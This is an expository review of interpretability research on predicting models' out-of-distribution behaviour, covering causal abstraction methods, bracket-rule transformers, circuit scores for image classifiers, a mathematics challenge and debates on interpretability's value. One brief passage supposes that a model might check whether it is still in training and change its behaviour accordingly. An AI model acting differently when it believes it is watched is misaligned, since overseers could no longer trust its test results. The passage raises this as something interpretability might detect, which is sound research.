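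In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) found that attention patterns could predict how small models behaved on new inputs without any causal test. Huang and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that only features that contribute to a model's answer can reliably signal how it will behave. Contributing to the answer isn't enough either, because Huang and colleagues found that some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was right. They suggest that the model computes these activations easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

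### Limits of the evidence

Someone has to propose a mechanism before DAS can find the mechanism's variables. Huang and colleagues took theirs from earlier research, and they suggest that automated tools could eventually propose mechanisms. They also suggest using structure that many tasks share, such as multiple-choice options, but they did this for the exam questions, and the gain was small.

The rule for the right answer stayed the same in all ten shifts. They therefore resemble snow on a camera lens rather than ice, which changes the rule itself. The method has no information about a new rule, so it would give no warning on ice.

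The balanced test sets also make the method look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose it flags 70% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, which is plausible for an AUC-ROC of 0.86. On a balanced test set, about 82% of the answers it flagged would be wrong. But with longer Harry Potter passages, the model was wrong only 4% of the time. Out of 1,000 of those answers, the method would flag 28 of the 40 wrong ones and 144 of the 960 right ones, so only about 16% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

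The results under shift come from one small model. Huang and colleagues tested two others, but only on familiar city questions. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, counterfactual simulation with parsed answers scored 0.877, while the best confidence measure scored 0.649. They didn't run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because it required too much compute. An exact replication should be fairly easy to set up, because AIMS's *OOD-Prediction* provides 142,805 of the prompts, with labels for whether each of two models answered correctly.

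### Tests on code and mathematics in 2026

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) adapted both methods to a less artificial task. They had two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then judge with a single "yes" or "no" whether each program was correct. They used the methods to predict whether this verdict was right. The models were mediocre judges, with balanced accuracies between 57% and 74%.

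Forming the hypothesis required almost no knowledge of how a model judges code, only the assumption that some internal variable determines the verdict. DAS searched for this variable in six dimensions of the activation at the last token of the prompt. Counterfactual simulation measured how consistently the verdict carried over when this part of the activation was inserted into 16 other judgments.

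In one set of tests, they trained the methods on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on another. No problem appeared in both training and testing. The average AUC-ROCs were as follows:

| Method | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Last-token probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
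| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

Qwen's results resemble the earlier ones. The probe and the two causal methods did equally well on familiar programs, but the probe's performance fell more when the language changed. Value probing beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by a modest 0.042 on average, with a 95% margin of 0.021. For gpt-oss, neither causal method had a statistically significant lead.

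Value probing did as well as counterfactual simulation on Qwen, unlike in most of Huang and colleagues' tests. The extra runs in counterfactual simulation may add less information here because a verdict has only two values and the variable is at the last token, just before the answer. The choice of directions mattered. In a new language, value probes scored between 0.70 and 0.75 on the learned dimensions and between 0.48 and 0.61 on six random ones.

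In some layers of gpt-oss, the variable controlled the verdict but carried almost no information about whether the verdict was right. Swaps in these layers produced the intended verdict at least 91% of the time, but value probes on the same dimensions scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language.

The methods did worse when the type of programming problem changed than when the language changed. Campos and colleagues trained them on competition puzzles from LiveCodeBench and tested them on BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks using software libraries. For Qwen, counterfactual simulation scored 0.453 and value probing 0.485, both worse than guessing. With the two benchmarks swapped, they scored 0.680 and 0.695, close to the 0.669 for confidence. The causal methods also had no advantage in predicting whether the program itself was correct.

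Even where the methods worked, they mostly identified problems on which the model was an unreliable judge. They were much less able to tell which of its judgments on a given problem were wrong. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, all the trained methods for Qwen scored about 0.62 in a new language.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a related competition in which entrants predict from a model's internals whether it will solve altered versions of an olympiad mathematics problem it has already solved. For each problem, mathematicians wrote a short program that calculates the correct answer when the numbers change but the method of solution stays the same. In early trials on one model, a simple probe was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points) and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty was right 69%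 of the time (±10 points). Guessing would give 50%, and neither baseline used causal variables.

Anthropic tested other tools for reading activations, including SAEs, in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. AI agents with these tools were no better at judging whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour than an agent that saw only the transcript. This result is discouraging for predictions from internals in general, but it doesn't directly test Huang and colleagues' approach, which relies on a specific hypothesis about the task and uses swaps to check it.

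### What a snow version would require

An engineer could set up counterfactual simulation for a steering network without using any snowy images. The network that steers by the edge of the dark surface follows the rule θ = k(d − 1.5), where d is the distance to that edge. The engineer would first have to guess this rule, then use sunny frames to find the part of the activation that holds d. Copying that part from a frame where d is 1 metre into a frame where d is 2 metres should change the steering angle from 0.5k to −0.5k.

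When the car reached a snowy road, the system would insert the snowy frame's d into the network's runs on, say, 16 sunny frames and check whether every run produced the same steering angle as the snowy frame. Steering is continuous, so the engineer would have to decide how close the angles need to be. At 30 frames per second, the check would require 480 extra runs every second, although each could start at the layer where d is swapped in.

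To test whether the score predicts good driving, the engineer would still need snowy frames where the network steered correctly and others where it steered incorrectly. These are harder to label than yes-or-no answers, because several steering angles may be acceptable and a small error matters more if the network repeats it on the next frame.

The method might well detect a network that has lost its cue. If the snow left d in an unclear state, the sunny frames would probably produce a range of steering angles, and the score would be low. The method could also make the opposite mistake and give a low score to a network that steered well in the snow using LiDAR instead of its camera, because the camera variable no longer determined its steering.

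The tyre tracks are a more serious problem. When the car is centred on them, the network measures d as 0.9 metres and steers left. Inserting this d into sunny frames would produce the same angle, −0.6k, every time. The score would be high even as the car moved towards oncoming traffic, because the variable would still control the steering as it did in summer. The engineer would have to compare d with a measurement from outside the network, such as the car's distance from the road edge on a map, to catch the error.

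## Predicting which rule a model will follow on unseen inputs

Counterfactual simulation scores one answer at a time, after the new input has arrived. An engineer choosing a steering network in August would rather know then which rule it will follow in February, such as whether it will steer by the paint or by the edge of the dark surface. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, attempted this kind of prediction for several hundred small transformers, using only their internal activity on familiar inputs.

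### Two rules for brackets

In the main experiment, each network read a string of up to 40 round brackets and output "true" or "false". The training data fitted two rules. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, the brackets must also pair up properly, as in "(())()". Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j, and let n be the length of the string. The rules are

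equal count: o(n) = c(n)

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

The string "())(" is true under the equal-count rule because it has two brackets of each kind, but false under the nesting rule because its third bracket has no opening bracket to match.

Half of the training strings satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, and half satisfied neither, so a network could classify all of them correctly with either rule. The OOD test consisted of 1,000 strings with equal counts and improper nesting, a combination absent from the training data. Li and colleagues define OOD accuracy as the share of these strings that a network labels false, so it measures agreement with the nesting rule. A network that scores 0% hasn't made a mistake, since nothing in its training favoured nesting over counting.

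They trained 270 networks with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Each of the 18 combinations had 15 networks, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on ID strings.

### Three groups of networks

On the OOD strings, the networks formed three groups:

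| Rule on OOD strings | OOD accuracy | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal count | near 0% | 72 of the 90 single-layer networks and some deeper ones |
| Nesting | high | only networks with two or three layers |
| First symbol: true if the string starts with an opening bracket | about 55% | 18 single-layer networks without weight decay |

The first-symbol group scored about 55% because that share of the OOD strings starts with a closing bracket. These networks can't have used the same rule on ID strings, because it would have classified all of the true strings correctly but only half of the false ones, for an accuracy of 75%, and the networks scored at least 99%. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on ID strings but not elsewhere. Many of the single-layer networks that ended up counting had the same OOD accuracy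 earlier in training. With weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts of a network, no single-layer network ended up in this group.

An explanation such as "it counts the brackets" could therefore correctly describe how one of these 18 networks handles every familiar string but be wrong about most of what it does on unfamiliar ones.

The boundaries between the groups are unclear, although Li and colleagues describe following a rule as all-or-nothing. Only 28 of the 270 networks reached an OOD accuracy of 90%, and only three labelled every OOD string false. The three-layer networks covered almost the whole range of OOD accuracy. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the data could move OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points, so two networks with the same design and nearly perfect ID scores could give opposite answers on the OOD strings.

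### Attention heads that track nesting

An attention head divides its attention among the tokens it has read. These networks gave their answer at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues examined how each head divided its attention at that marker. They call position j a violation if the string up to and including j has more closing brackets, c(j), than opening brackets, o(j). In "())(", the difference o(j) − c(j) is 1, 0, −1 and 0 at the four positions, so only the third position is a violation.

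A head tracks violations on a string if a single attention threshold separates the violations from the other brackets. Suppose a string has four brackets, only the third is a violation, and a head gives them 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 of its attention. The head tracks violations on this string because a threshold of 0.5 separates the third bracket from the rest. It would also do so if it gave the third bracket clearly less attention than each of the others. A head counts as hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets.

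Nearly all of these heads belonged to one of two types:

- **Violation-detecting heads** always attend more to the violations.
- **Sign-matching heads** attend to the violations if the last bracket is one, and to the other brackets if it isn't.

Among the networks with a hierarchical head on ID strings, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads and 8% had both.

The prediction rests on the intuition that a network following the equal-count rule doesn't need to track where the violations are, because that rule depends only on the final totals. If a head tracks them anyway, the network's rule probably depends on nesting.

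### How well the heads predicted the rule

Li and colleagues tested this on the 180 networks with two or three layers, and classed a network as nesting if it labelled more than half of the OOD strings false. Of the networks with a hierarchical head on ID strings, 96% were nesting. The absence of such a head was less informative, because 32% of the nesting networks had none. Wen and colleagues had earlier shown that, in theory, a transformer can check nesting while spreading its attention evenly, in which case there is no attention pattern to find.

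They also compared the heads with two other predictors on networks held out from the fitting. One was a classifier that used five general statistics of attention on ID strings, such as the largest share that any bracket received. The other used only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay. These are the AUC-ROCs for picking out the nesting networks:

| Predictor | Networks with familiar settings | Networks with an unseen setting |
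|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head on ID strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For combinations of depth and weight decay that were in the fitting data, the best predictor used no information from inside the networks. A third of the 270 networks had a single layer, and single-layer networks never learn nesting, so the number of layers is enough to settle many cases. For a combination missing from the fitting data, this predictor fell almost to chance, while the attention patterns still had some predictive value, with an AUC-ROC of 0.73. This second case is more relevant to anyone with a new design, but a score of 0.73 still means that more than a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong order.

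The general statistics did at least as well as the hierarchical heads, even though nobody designed the statistics with nesting in mind. So understanding what the heads track didn't make the predictions more accurate, but it did reduce the data needed to make them. A person can guess from the rule itself how these heads relate to nesting, while the classifier has to learn how the statistics relate to OOD behaviour from many networks whose behaviour has already been measured.

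### A second test with English questions

The other experiment used 79 larger transformers, each with about 19 million weights, that turned English statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can produce this question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These are the same word in every in-distribution sentence.

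The main-clause rule and the first-auxiliary rule turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. The main-clause rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All 79 networks, which differed essentially only in their random seeds, were perfect on in-distribution sentences. But on sentences like this one, some followed the main-clause rule and others followed the first-auxiliary rule.

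Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, just before the network began its question, placed more than 0.2 of their attention on the main-clause auxiliary in at least 80% of in-distribution sentences. They found such heads in 59 networks, 76% of which followed the main-clause rule out of distribution. Of all the networks that followed the rule out of distribution, 85% had such a head.

These percentages imply that 45 of the 59 networks with the head followed the main-clause rule, as did 8 of the 20 without it. Predicting the main-clause rule only for networks with the head would therefore have been right for 57 of the 79 networks (72%). Predicting it for every network would have been right for 53 (67%), so the head is informative but improves on a constant guess by only four networks.

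The result is understandably weaker than for brackets, because the main-clause auxiliary in the ID sentences is also the first auxiliary. A network that moves the first auxiliary would have to find the same word as one that moves the main-clause auxiliary, so attention to "does" in the unicorn sentence fits both rules.

### Removing the heads that predict nesting

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, removing them should make a network follow the rule less often. To test this, Li and colleagues took a network trained on brackets and forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. This stops the heads from tracking violations but leaves the rest of the network intact.

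After the researchers changed the attention heads, networks with violation-detecting heads nested less, as expected, but networks with sign-matching heads nested more. The sign-matching heads had therefore been reducing nesting, even though they were about as strongly associated with it as the violation-detecting heads. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced each head's attention with its average. It also held when they changed one head at a time, though the effects were smaller.

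This result is less striking than it sounds because Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on OOD strings for the ablation comparison, but used heads identified on ID strings for the prediction. The groups differ because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ID strings switched to favouring violations on OOD strings. When they sorted the heads by ID behaviour instead, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. So the heads that somebody could have found in advance appeared, on the whole, to support the rule they were used to predict.

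The question-forming networks are a clearer case of prediction without causation, because the researchers identified the heads using only ID sentences. Removing the heads changed the average probability of the main-clause auxiliary by less than one percentage point, and all 59 networks remained perfect on ID sentences. The heads gave some information about which rule a network would follow, but they did not seem to contribute to that behavior, at least as far as these ablations could detect.

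It isn't clear why a network would develop a head that works against the network's own rule. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are a side effect of learning to nest, or that these heads malfunction on out-of-distribution strings. They reject the idea that the heads are leftovers like the first-symbol rule, because weight decay made the heads more common.

Forcing the heads to spread their attention evenly lowered accuracy on in-distribution (ID) strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on out-of-distribution (OOD) strings. Across the networks, the effects on ID and OOD accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.24). An engineer who ran this ablation only on ID strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. One possible reason is that the networks have backup mechanisms that work on familiar inputs but fail on others.

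### Does a predictor have to be a cause?

Li and colleagues argue that an explanation succeeds if it predicts what a model will do on unseen inputs, whether or not the pattern it describes causes the behaviour. They compare this with genetics, where researchers have used correlations alone to link red hair to the effect of painkillers. Their view conflicts with Huang and colleagues' claim that only causal features are reliable signals.

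Huang and colleagues predicted which of one model's answers were wrong, while Li and colleagues predicted one fact about each of many networks. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, causal variables outperformed the other signals. That makes it sensible to look for causes first, but no number of such results could show that every other kind of signal is unreliable. The question-forming heads in Li and colleagues' experiments are a modest counterexample to that claim, though they don't show that correlations are dependable in general.

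Each approach also assumes that what was measured still holds in new cases. A correlation between heads and rules helps with a new network only if that network resembles the ones studied, and the drop from 0.85 to 0.73 for unseen settings suggests that the correlation can quickly become less useful. Causal experiments need only one network, but a component's effect has to be similar on the new inputs, and the correlation of 0.24 suggests that it may not be.

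The need for a population of networks is the bigger obstacle for most teams. A carmaker may have only a handful of candidates, each expensive to train, and no record of which internal patterns were associated with good driving in snow. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may not hold for real models, and that individual attention heads matter less in larger models.

Researchers can also combine causal analysis with prediction. In a 2026 study cited by Li and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues inspected a language model's attention patterns, inferred an input that should mislead it, and used this "visual illusion" to check their causal account. This approach needs only one model, but researchers must understand the mechanism well enough to devise the input.

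### Ranking image classifiers by the depth of their circuits

Two studies from 2026 use a network's circuit to compute a score that predicts how well the network will handle new images, without identifying which rule it follows. *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes one score for choosing a vision transformer before deployment and another for monitoring it afterwards.

Both start from a circuit in which each connection has a weight instead of being simply in or out. According to Papernotes' *Inside-Out*, a third-party summary of the study, the weight of a connection e is

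c(e) = average over images x of KL(output without e, normal output),

where KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of class probabilities. Calculating it doesn't require the right answers.

Dependency Depth Bias, the score for choosing a network, is the logarithm of the ratio of the total weight of deep connections to the total weight of shallow ones. If the deep connections add up to 6 and the shallow ones to 2, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. The idea is that early layers respond to features such as texture, which change with the conditions, while later layers represent what the object is.

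The monitoring score, Circuit Shift Score, measures how much the weights change between familiar and new images. The best version compares only the order of the weights. If four connections rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by importance on familiar images and 2, 1, 3, 4 on new ones, their rank correlation is 0.8, on a scale from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. A lower correlation means the network has rerouted more of its computation, and Peng and colleagues expect its accuracy to have fallen further.

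The tests of Dependency Depth Bias used tissue slides from unfamiliar hospitals, wildlife photographs from new camera locations, and PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The tests of Circuit Shift Score also used satellite images from later years, and ordinary photographs with artificial blur, frost and snow at five strengths.

The reported gains over the best existing measures average 13.4% and 34.1%. Judging by the figures in Papernotes, these are differences between average scores (0.766 against 0.632, and 0.811 against 0.470). Each score combines three measures of correlation with the true OOD accuracy. The method that scored 0.632 simply ranks the networks by their accuracy on familiar images.

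On PACS, familiar accuracy predicted OOD accuracy almost as well as the circuit score did. The supplement to *Inside-Out* gives separate results for all 12 ways of training on one style and testing on another. The average rank correlation with OOD accuracy was 0.896 for the circuit score (the version of Dependency Depth Bias that counts connections to the output) and 0.880 for familiar accuracy. The circuit score had the higher correlation in 10 of the 12 cases, usually by very little. Most of its overall lead must therefore come from the tissue-slide and wildlife datasets.

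Accuracy on familiar images did so well partly because the networks varied widely in quality. They ranged from networks with no pretraining, which averaged 48% on familiar PACS images and 20% on the other styles, to networks pretrained on millions of pictures, which averaged above 90% and 65%. Almost any measure of quality would separate those two groups. Choosing among good candidates is harder. Networks pretrained on the largest version of ImageNet averaged 96.6% on familiar images and 67.7% on other styles, while those that started from OpenAI's CLIP averaged 92.1% and 69.5%. Choosing by accuracy on familiar images would have favoured the ImageNet group, which did slightly worse on other styles.

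For monitoring, the size of the gain depended heavily on the shift. On tissue slides, Papernotes reports a rank correlation of 0.807 for Circuit Shift Score and 0.273 for the best alternative. On PACS, the figures were 0.983 and 0.617, but the nine test sets were random thirds of only three styles, so this is weak evidence about other changes of style. The circuit added practically nothing on the photographs with artificial snow, frost and blur, the only collection that included snow. The score reached 0.961 there, and a method that relies only on the network's confidence in its answers reached 0.957.

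### Comparing circuits across training conditions

Circuit Shift Score can't be calculated until the new images arrive, and Dependency Depth Bias also uses unlabelled images from the new conditions. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, try to do without them. For each class i, such as "dog", they extract one circuit from images in one condition and another from images in a second condition. A function κ then compares two circuits as diagrams of connections and gives a similarity between 0 and 1. With c classes, the Circuit Alignment Score is

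CAS = (1/c) Σᵢ κ(Cᵢ, C′ᵢ) − [1/(c(c − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} κ(Cᵢ, C′ⱼ),

where C and C′ are the circuits from the two conditions. Suppose the two dog circuits have a similarity of 0.8 and the two horse circuits 0.6, while dog and horse circuits have similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 across the conditions. The score is then 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. It falls if a class's circuit changes with the conditions, and also if different classes start to share a circuit.

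This prediction requires images from several known conditions as well as the network's weights, although Banerjee and colleagues describe it as using the weights alone. On PACS, they trained networks on three styles, compared the circuits for those styles, and used the result to predict accuracy on the fourth. When they used only one style, there were no circuits from other styles to compare, and the score's rank correlation with OOD accuracy was about 0.39 to 0.52. A team with only sunny recordings would have the same problem. If it also had recordings from rain and darkness, it could calculate the score, but it would still have to assume that a network whose circuits stay similar in rain will also work in snow.

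Their main test ranked 48 networks with four architectures, including simple fully connected ones and vision transformers, and four training methods. Besides PACS, it used Office-Home, which has 65 classes, and DomainNet, which has 345. The shifts were again mostly changes of visual style, not weather. These are the rank correlations with OOD accuracy:

| Score | New images needed? | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
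|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | No | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on familiar images | No | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Circuit Alignment Score, vision transformers only | No | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Dependency Depth Bias, vision transformers only | Yes | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Circuit Shift Score, vision transformers only | Yes | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

In this study, the circuit score's lead over familiar accuracy is substantial and consistent. But familiar accuracy reached 0.73 on PACS here and 0.88 in Peng and colleagues' tests, as high as the circuit score's result. The two studies used different networks and training procedures, so a comparison like this depends heavily on which candidates are in the pool.

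The Circuit Alignment Score has a smaller advantage when measured by how many networks a team would need to test. To be sure of including the best of the 48 networks for cartoons, a team would have had to test the top five by Circuit Alignment Score, the top seven by accuracy on familiar inputs, or the top 18 by a confidence measure. The circuit score would save two tests compared with accuracy, but the team would have to extract circuits from all 48 networks.

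Banerjee and colleagues also claim to have the first provably consistent predictor of this kind. Their theorem concerns two networks whose scores differ by m on average over all possible conditions, with a variance of σ² from one condition to the next. With M conditions sampled at random, the chance of ranking the two in the wrong order is at most

σ² / (M·m²).

If m and σ are both 0.1, this limit is 1/M, so with the three training styles of PACS the order could still be wrong a third of the time. "Wrong" here means different from the order the circuit score would give with unlimited conditions. To extend the result to OOD accuracy, the proof assumes that a network with higher OOD accuracy always has a higher average score, which is what a team would want to establish. Banerjee and colleagues say they have not proved this and offer their correlations as support, but a correlation of 0.88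 still allows many pairs to be in the wrong order.

Makou and colleagues found that repeating a search can return different connections for the same mechanism, so some of the change the score measures between paintings and photographs may come from the search.

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) argues that studying individual features and circuits often gives little warning of failures in deployment. It recommends measuring the network as a whole, much as doctors use biomarkers that can indicate a disease without explaining it. The bracket experiments give this argument some support, since five general statistics predicted the rule as well as the hierarchical heads did.

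### A few labelled examples as a rival

A much simpler alternative to all of these methods is to label a few of the new inputs and count how many each model gets right. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues compared the two kinds of method in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (2023). They tried to rank language models that performed similarly on familiar text by how well they would do on a new kind of text. One approach used feature attributions to check whether a model relied on a suspicious shortcut, such as word overlap between two sentences. This could help with the ranking, but accuracy on a handful of labelled examples was a surprisingly strong baseline, especially when nobody knew much about the shift in advance.

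A short calculation makes that less surprising. Suppose one network is right on 80% of snowy images and another on 50%. If each classifies ten random snowy images, the better network scores higher about 89% of the time. If the accuracies are 80% and 75%, ten images are far too few, because the better network scores higher only about half the time and many of the other results are ties. An attribution or a circuit score could be more useful for such close comparisons, but the rank correlations above come from pools in which the networks differed widely.

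In the bracket experiment, testing a network on one out-of-distribution string would usually have been enough to tell whether it counted brackets or tracked their nesting. The hierarchical heads are useful only to someone who doesn't have such a string or hasn't thought to write one.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

Štefánik and colleagues proposed an olympiad competition in which each entry is given the type of alteration to expect, then predicts whether a model's success on a problem will carry over to the altered versions. The organisers obtain the correct labels by running each model on many variants of the problem.

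The organisers define success leniently. A model counts as fragile on a problem only if it fails most of the variants, so one that fails 40% of them would count as robust. In practice, the organisers plan to leave out unclear cases, which makes the labels more reliable but the task easier than judging an arbitrary problem.

The planned competition has 150 problems for training and 30 secret ones for testing, half of them never published. With at least eight models, that gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. A separate track for models with fewer than 10 billion weights is meant for methods that need a lot of computation, such as SAEs. Entries may use up to an hour per problem on a machine with eight GPUs, which is far more computation than a car could use on a camera frame.

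In the early trials, the probe scored 58% and the uncertainty classifier 69%, but their margins of error overlap, so the uncertainty signal may not be better. A planned third baseline would estimate the extent to which the model had memorised its solution from the training data.

A high score in the competition may not show that an entry has found out anything about a particular model. Each test problem appears with every model, and some problems may have variants that most models fail. An entry could beat guessing by learning to recognise those problems. Similarly, the methods that Campos and colleagues tested on code mostly identified difficult problems. The organisers intend to report results separately for each model and each type of alteration, but comparing the models on the same problem would be a better check, because an entry would then have to find a difference between the models.

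## What interpretability adds to testing before deployment

A carmaker can test how a steering network handles snow by driving the car in winter, with a person ready to take the wheel. Examining the network's internals before winter is worthwhile only if it adds something to that test.

No company can test its cars in every condition, so a prediction could cover some of the gaps. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports that the robotaxi company has driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions. Suppose it had driven 50,000 of them without a serious failure. If failures are independent, a true rate of one per 17,000 miles would still produce that record about 5% of the time. Waymo had 60 vehicles in Denver in November 2026, according to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. If each drove 100 miles a day, together they would cover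 17,000 miles in under three days.

Some failures are also too harmful to discover in use. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some had trouble on flooded roads in Texas. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company updated its software but had to pause service in Atlanta when another car drove into a flooded street. In November, several cars stalled in San Francisco during heavy rain. Knowing about the problem from earlier failures was evidently not enough to fix it everywhere.

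Two models with equal test scores can also work differently, like the networks that follow the paint and those that follow the edge of the asphalt. A Waymo car in Denver drove into a farmers' market because, according to a city official, somebody had moved a road closure sign and the car treated it as the edge of the road. A car that relied on the sign and a car that recognised the closed area would presumably have done equally well in a test where every sign was in its proper place.

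### Three criteria for explanations

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that explanations could count as a form of model evaluation alongside test scores. They set three conditions:

- **Falsifiable:** an experiment could show the explanation to be wrong.
- **Reproducible:** repeated analyses find the same mechanism, and small changes to the inputs don't alter the finding.
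- **Predictive:** the explanation says what the model will do in conditions where nobody has tested it.

The main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where it has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose all doctors in the training data are men and all men are doctors, and a researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model is biased, or to men, in which case it isn't. Both explanations fit all of the training data, so repeated checks on that data can't show which is right. They lead to different predictions for a sentence about a female doctor, so a researcher can only decide between them by testing a prediction about such a sentence.

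Lee and colleagues rate four kinds of method against their criteria. Concept bottlenecks are models that score named concepts, such as the scenario types in Motional's car, and then base their output on those scores.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
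| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three criteria, which seems right, but some of the individual ratings are debatable. Attention patterns get a "no" for prediction, although they helped predict which rule a network would follow in the bracket experiments. The "yes" for probes seems generous, because a probe can give the same result every time on familiar questions and still fail when the currency sign changes.

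The criteria also overlap. Lee and colleagues at one point require a reproducible explanation to hold on out-of-distribution inputs, but later count both interpretations of the neuron as reproducible. Under the stricter definition, reproducibility already includes much of what they require for prediction.

Lee and colleagues suggest a way to predict failures before anybody has noticed a problem. If a model's internal representations of profession and gender turn out to be entangled, researchers could write test sentences that pair professions and genders in unusual ways. But entanglement can be measured in several ways, which can lead to different predictions, and Lee and colleagues don't choose between them. So far this is only a proposal for how to find tests, and it has no record of success.

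The position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging explanations by the concrete decisions they make possible outside interpretability research. By that standard, predicting that a car will drift left in snow is useful if it leads the company to change the car, the test plan or the launch date. Even a correct prediction does not make the service safer if the company changes none of these.

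### Is there a shortcut to running the system?

In *The limited upside of interpretability*, Park (2022) doubts that detailed study of a model's internals could yield such predictions for very capable AI. He starts from a distinction ecologists have used. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in the distant future without working through every moment in between, but the only way to find out the future state of a computationally irreducible system is to let it run.

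Park thinks many biological systems are like this, because they have many interacting parts and keep creating new situations for themselves. He argues that an advanced AI system interacting with its environment plausibly resembles them. If so, the most efficient way to predict the system's behaviour would be to run it in that environment, even if somebody could specify the environment completely. He compares the study of circuits to the Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate a brain from its smallest parts and, in his view, failed for this reason.

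Park allows that coarse predictions are possible. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules, and biologists can explain why most species produce about as many males as females without predicting the sex of any particular animal. But he expects such predictions to be limited in scope and to come more from simple models of the whole system than from its internal details.

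A commenter named Erik replied that coarse predictions may be the ones that matter. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a very strong chess program, without running it. But someone who found that a network searched through possible moves and gave high values to winning positions could guess, before seeing it play, that it played well. Similarly, researchers might find that a model was checking whether it was still in training, and that its behaviour changed when they altered the result of the check. Park agreed about detailed predictions but remained somewhat pessimistic about coarse ones.

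The network that follows the edge of the dark surface shows how a coarse prediction can work. On a straight road, the car can settle only where its rule gives a steering angle of 0, no matter how sharply it corrects or how much it wobbles first. An engineer who knows the rule can therefore predict the 60 cm shift in the tyre tracks. Predicting the car's exact path, or how an oncoming driver will react, would require knowing far more than the rule.

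The carmaker's main problem is a lack of test images, not irreducibility. It can run a steering network on one image in a fraction of a second, but in August it has no images of next February's roads, and the usefulness of simulated snow depends on how accurate the simulator is. Park's argument is more relevant to long interactions, in which each action changes the next situation.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* objects on more practical grounds that researchers have mostly discovered surprising behaviour through ordinary tests and used interpretability to explain it afterwards. The essay cites the example of grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. There are now a few counterexamples, such as the "visual illusion" that Gurnee and colleagues devised for a language model, but they are still rare enough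 that the objection is fair for most of the field.

### Judging a model by its behaviour

*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) argues that people can decide whether to trust a model without understanding how it works. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines this way, and heart patients learn to rely on their pacemakers.

In Shen's framework, trusting a model means trusting it to fulfil a contract, which specifies the inputs, the task and what counts as success. For example, a contract might require a steering network to stay within 20 cm of the lane's centre on 99% of snowy frames. People then collect evidence about whether the model will fulfil the contract. Shen concludes that being able to run the model at will is enough for this, because evaluators can try it on any data and any task, so interpretability is unnecessary. Shen also considers interpretability usually insufficient, since software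 engineers test a complicated program even after reading all its code.

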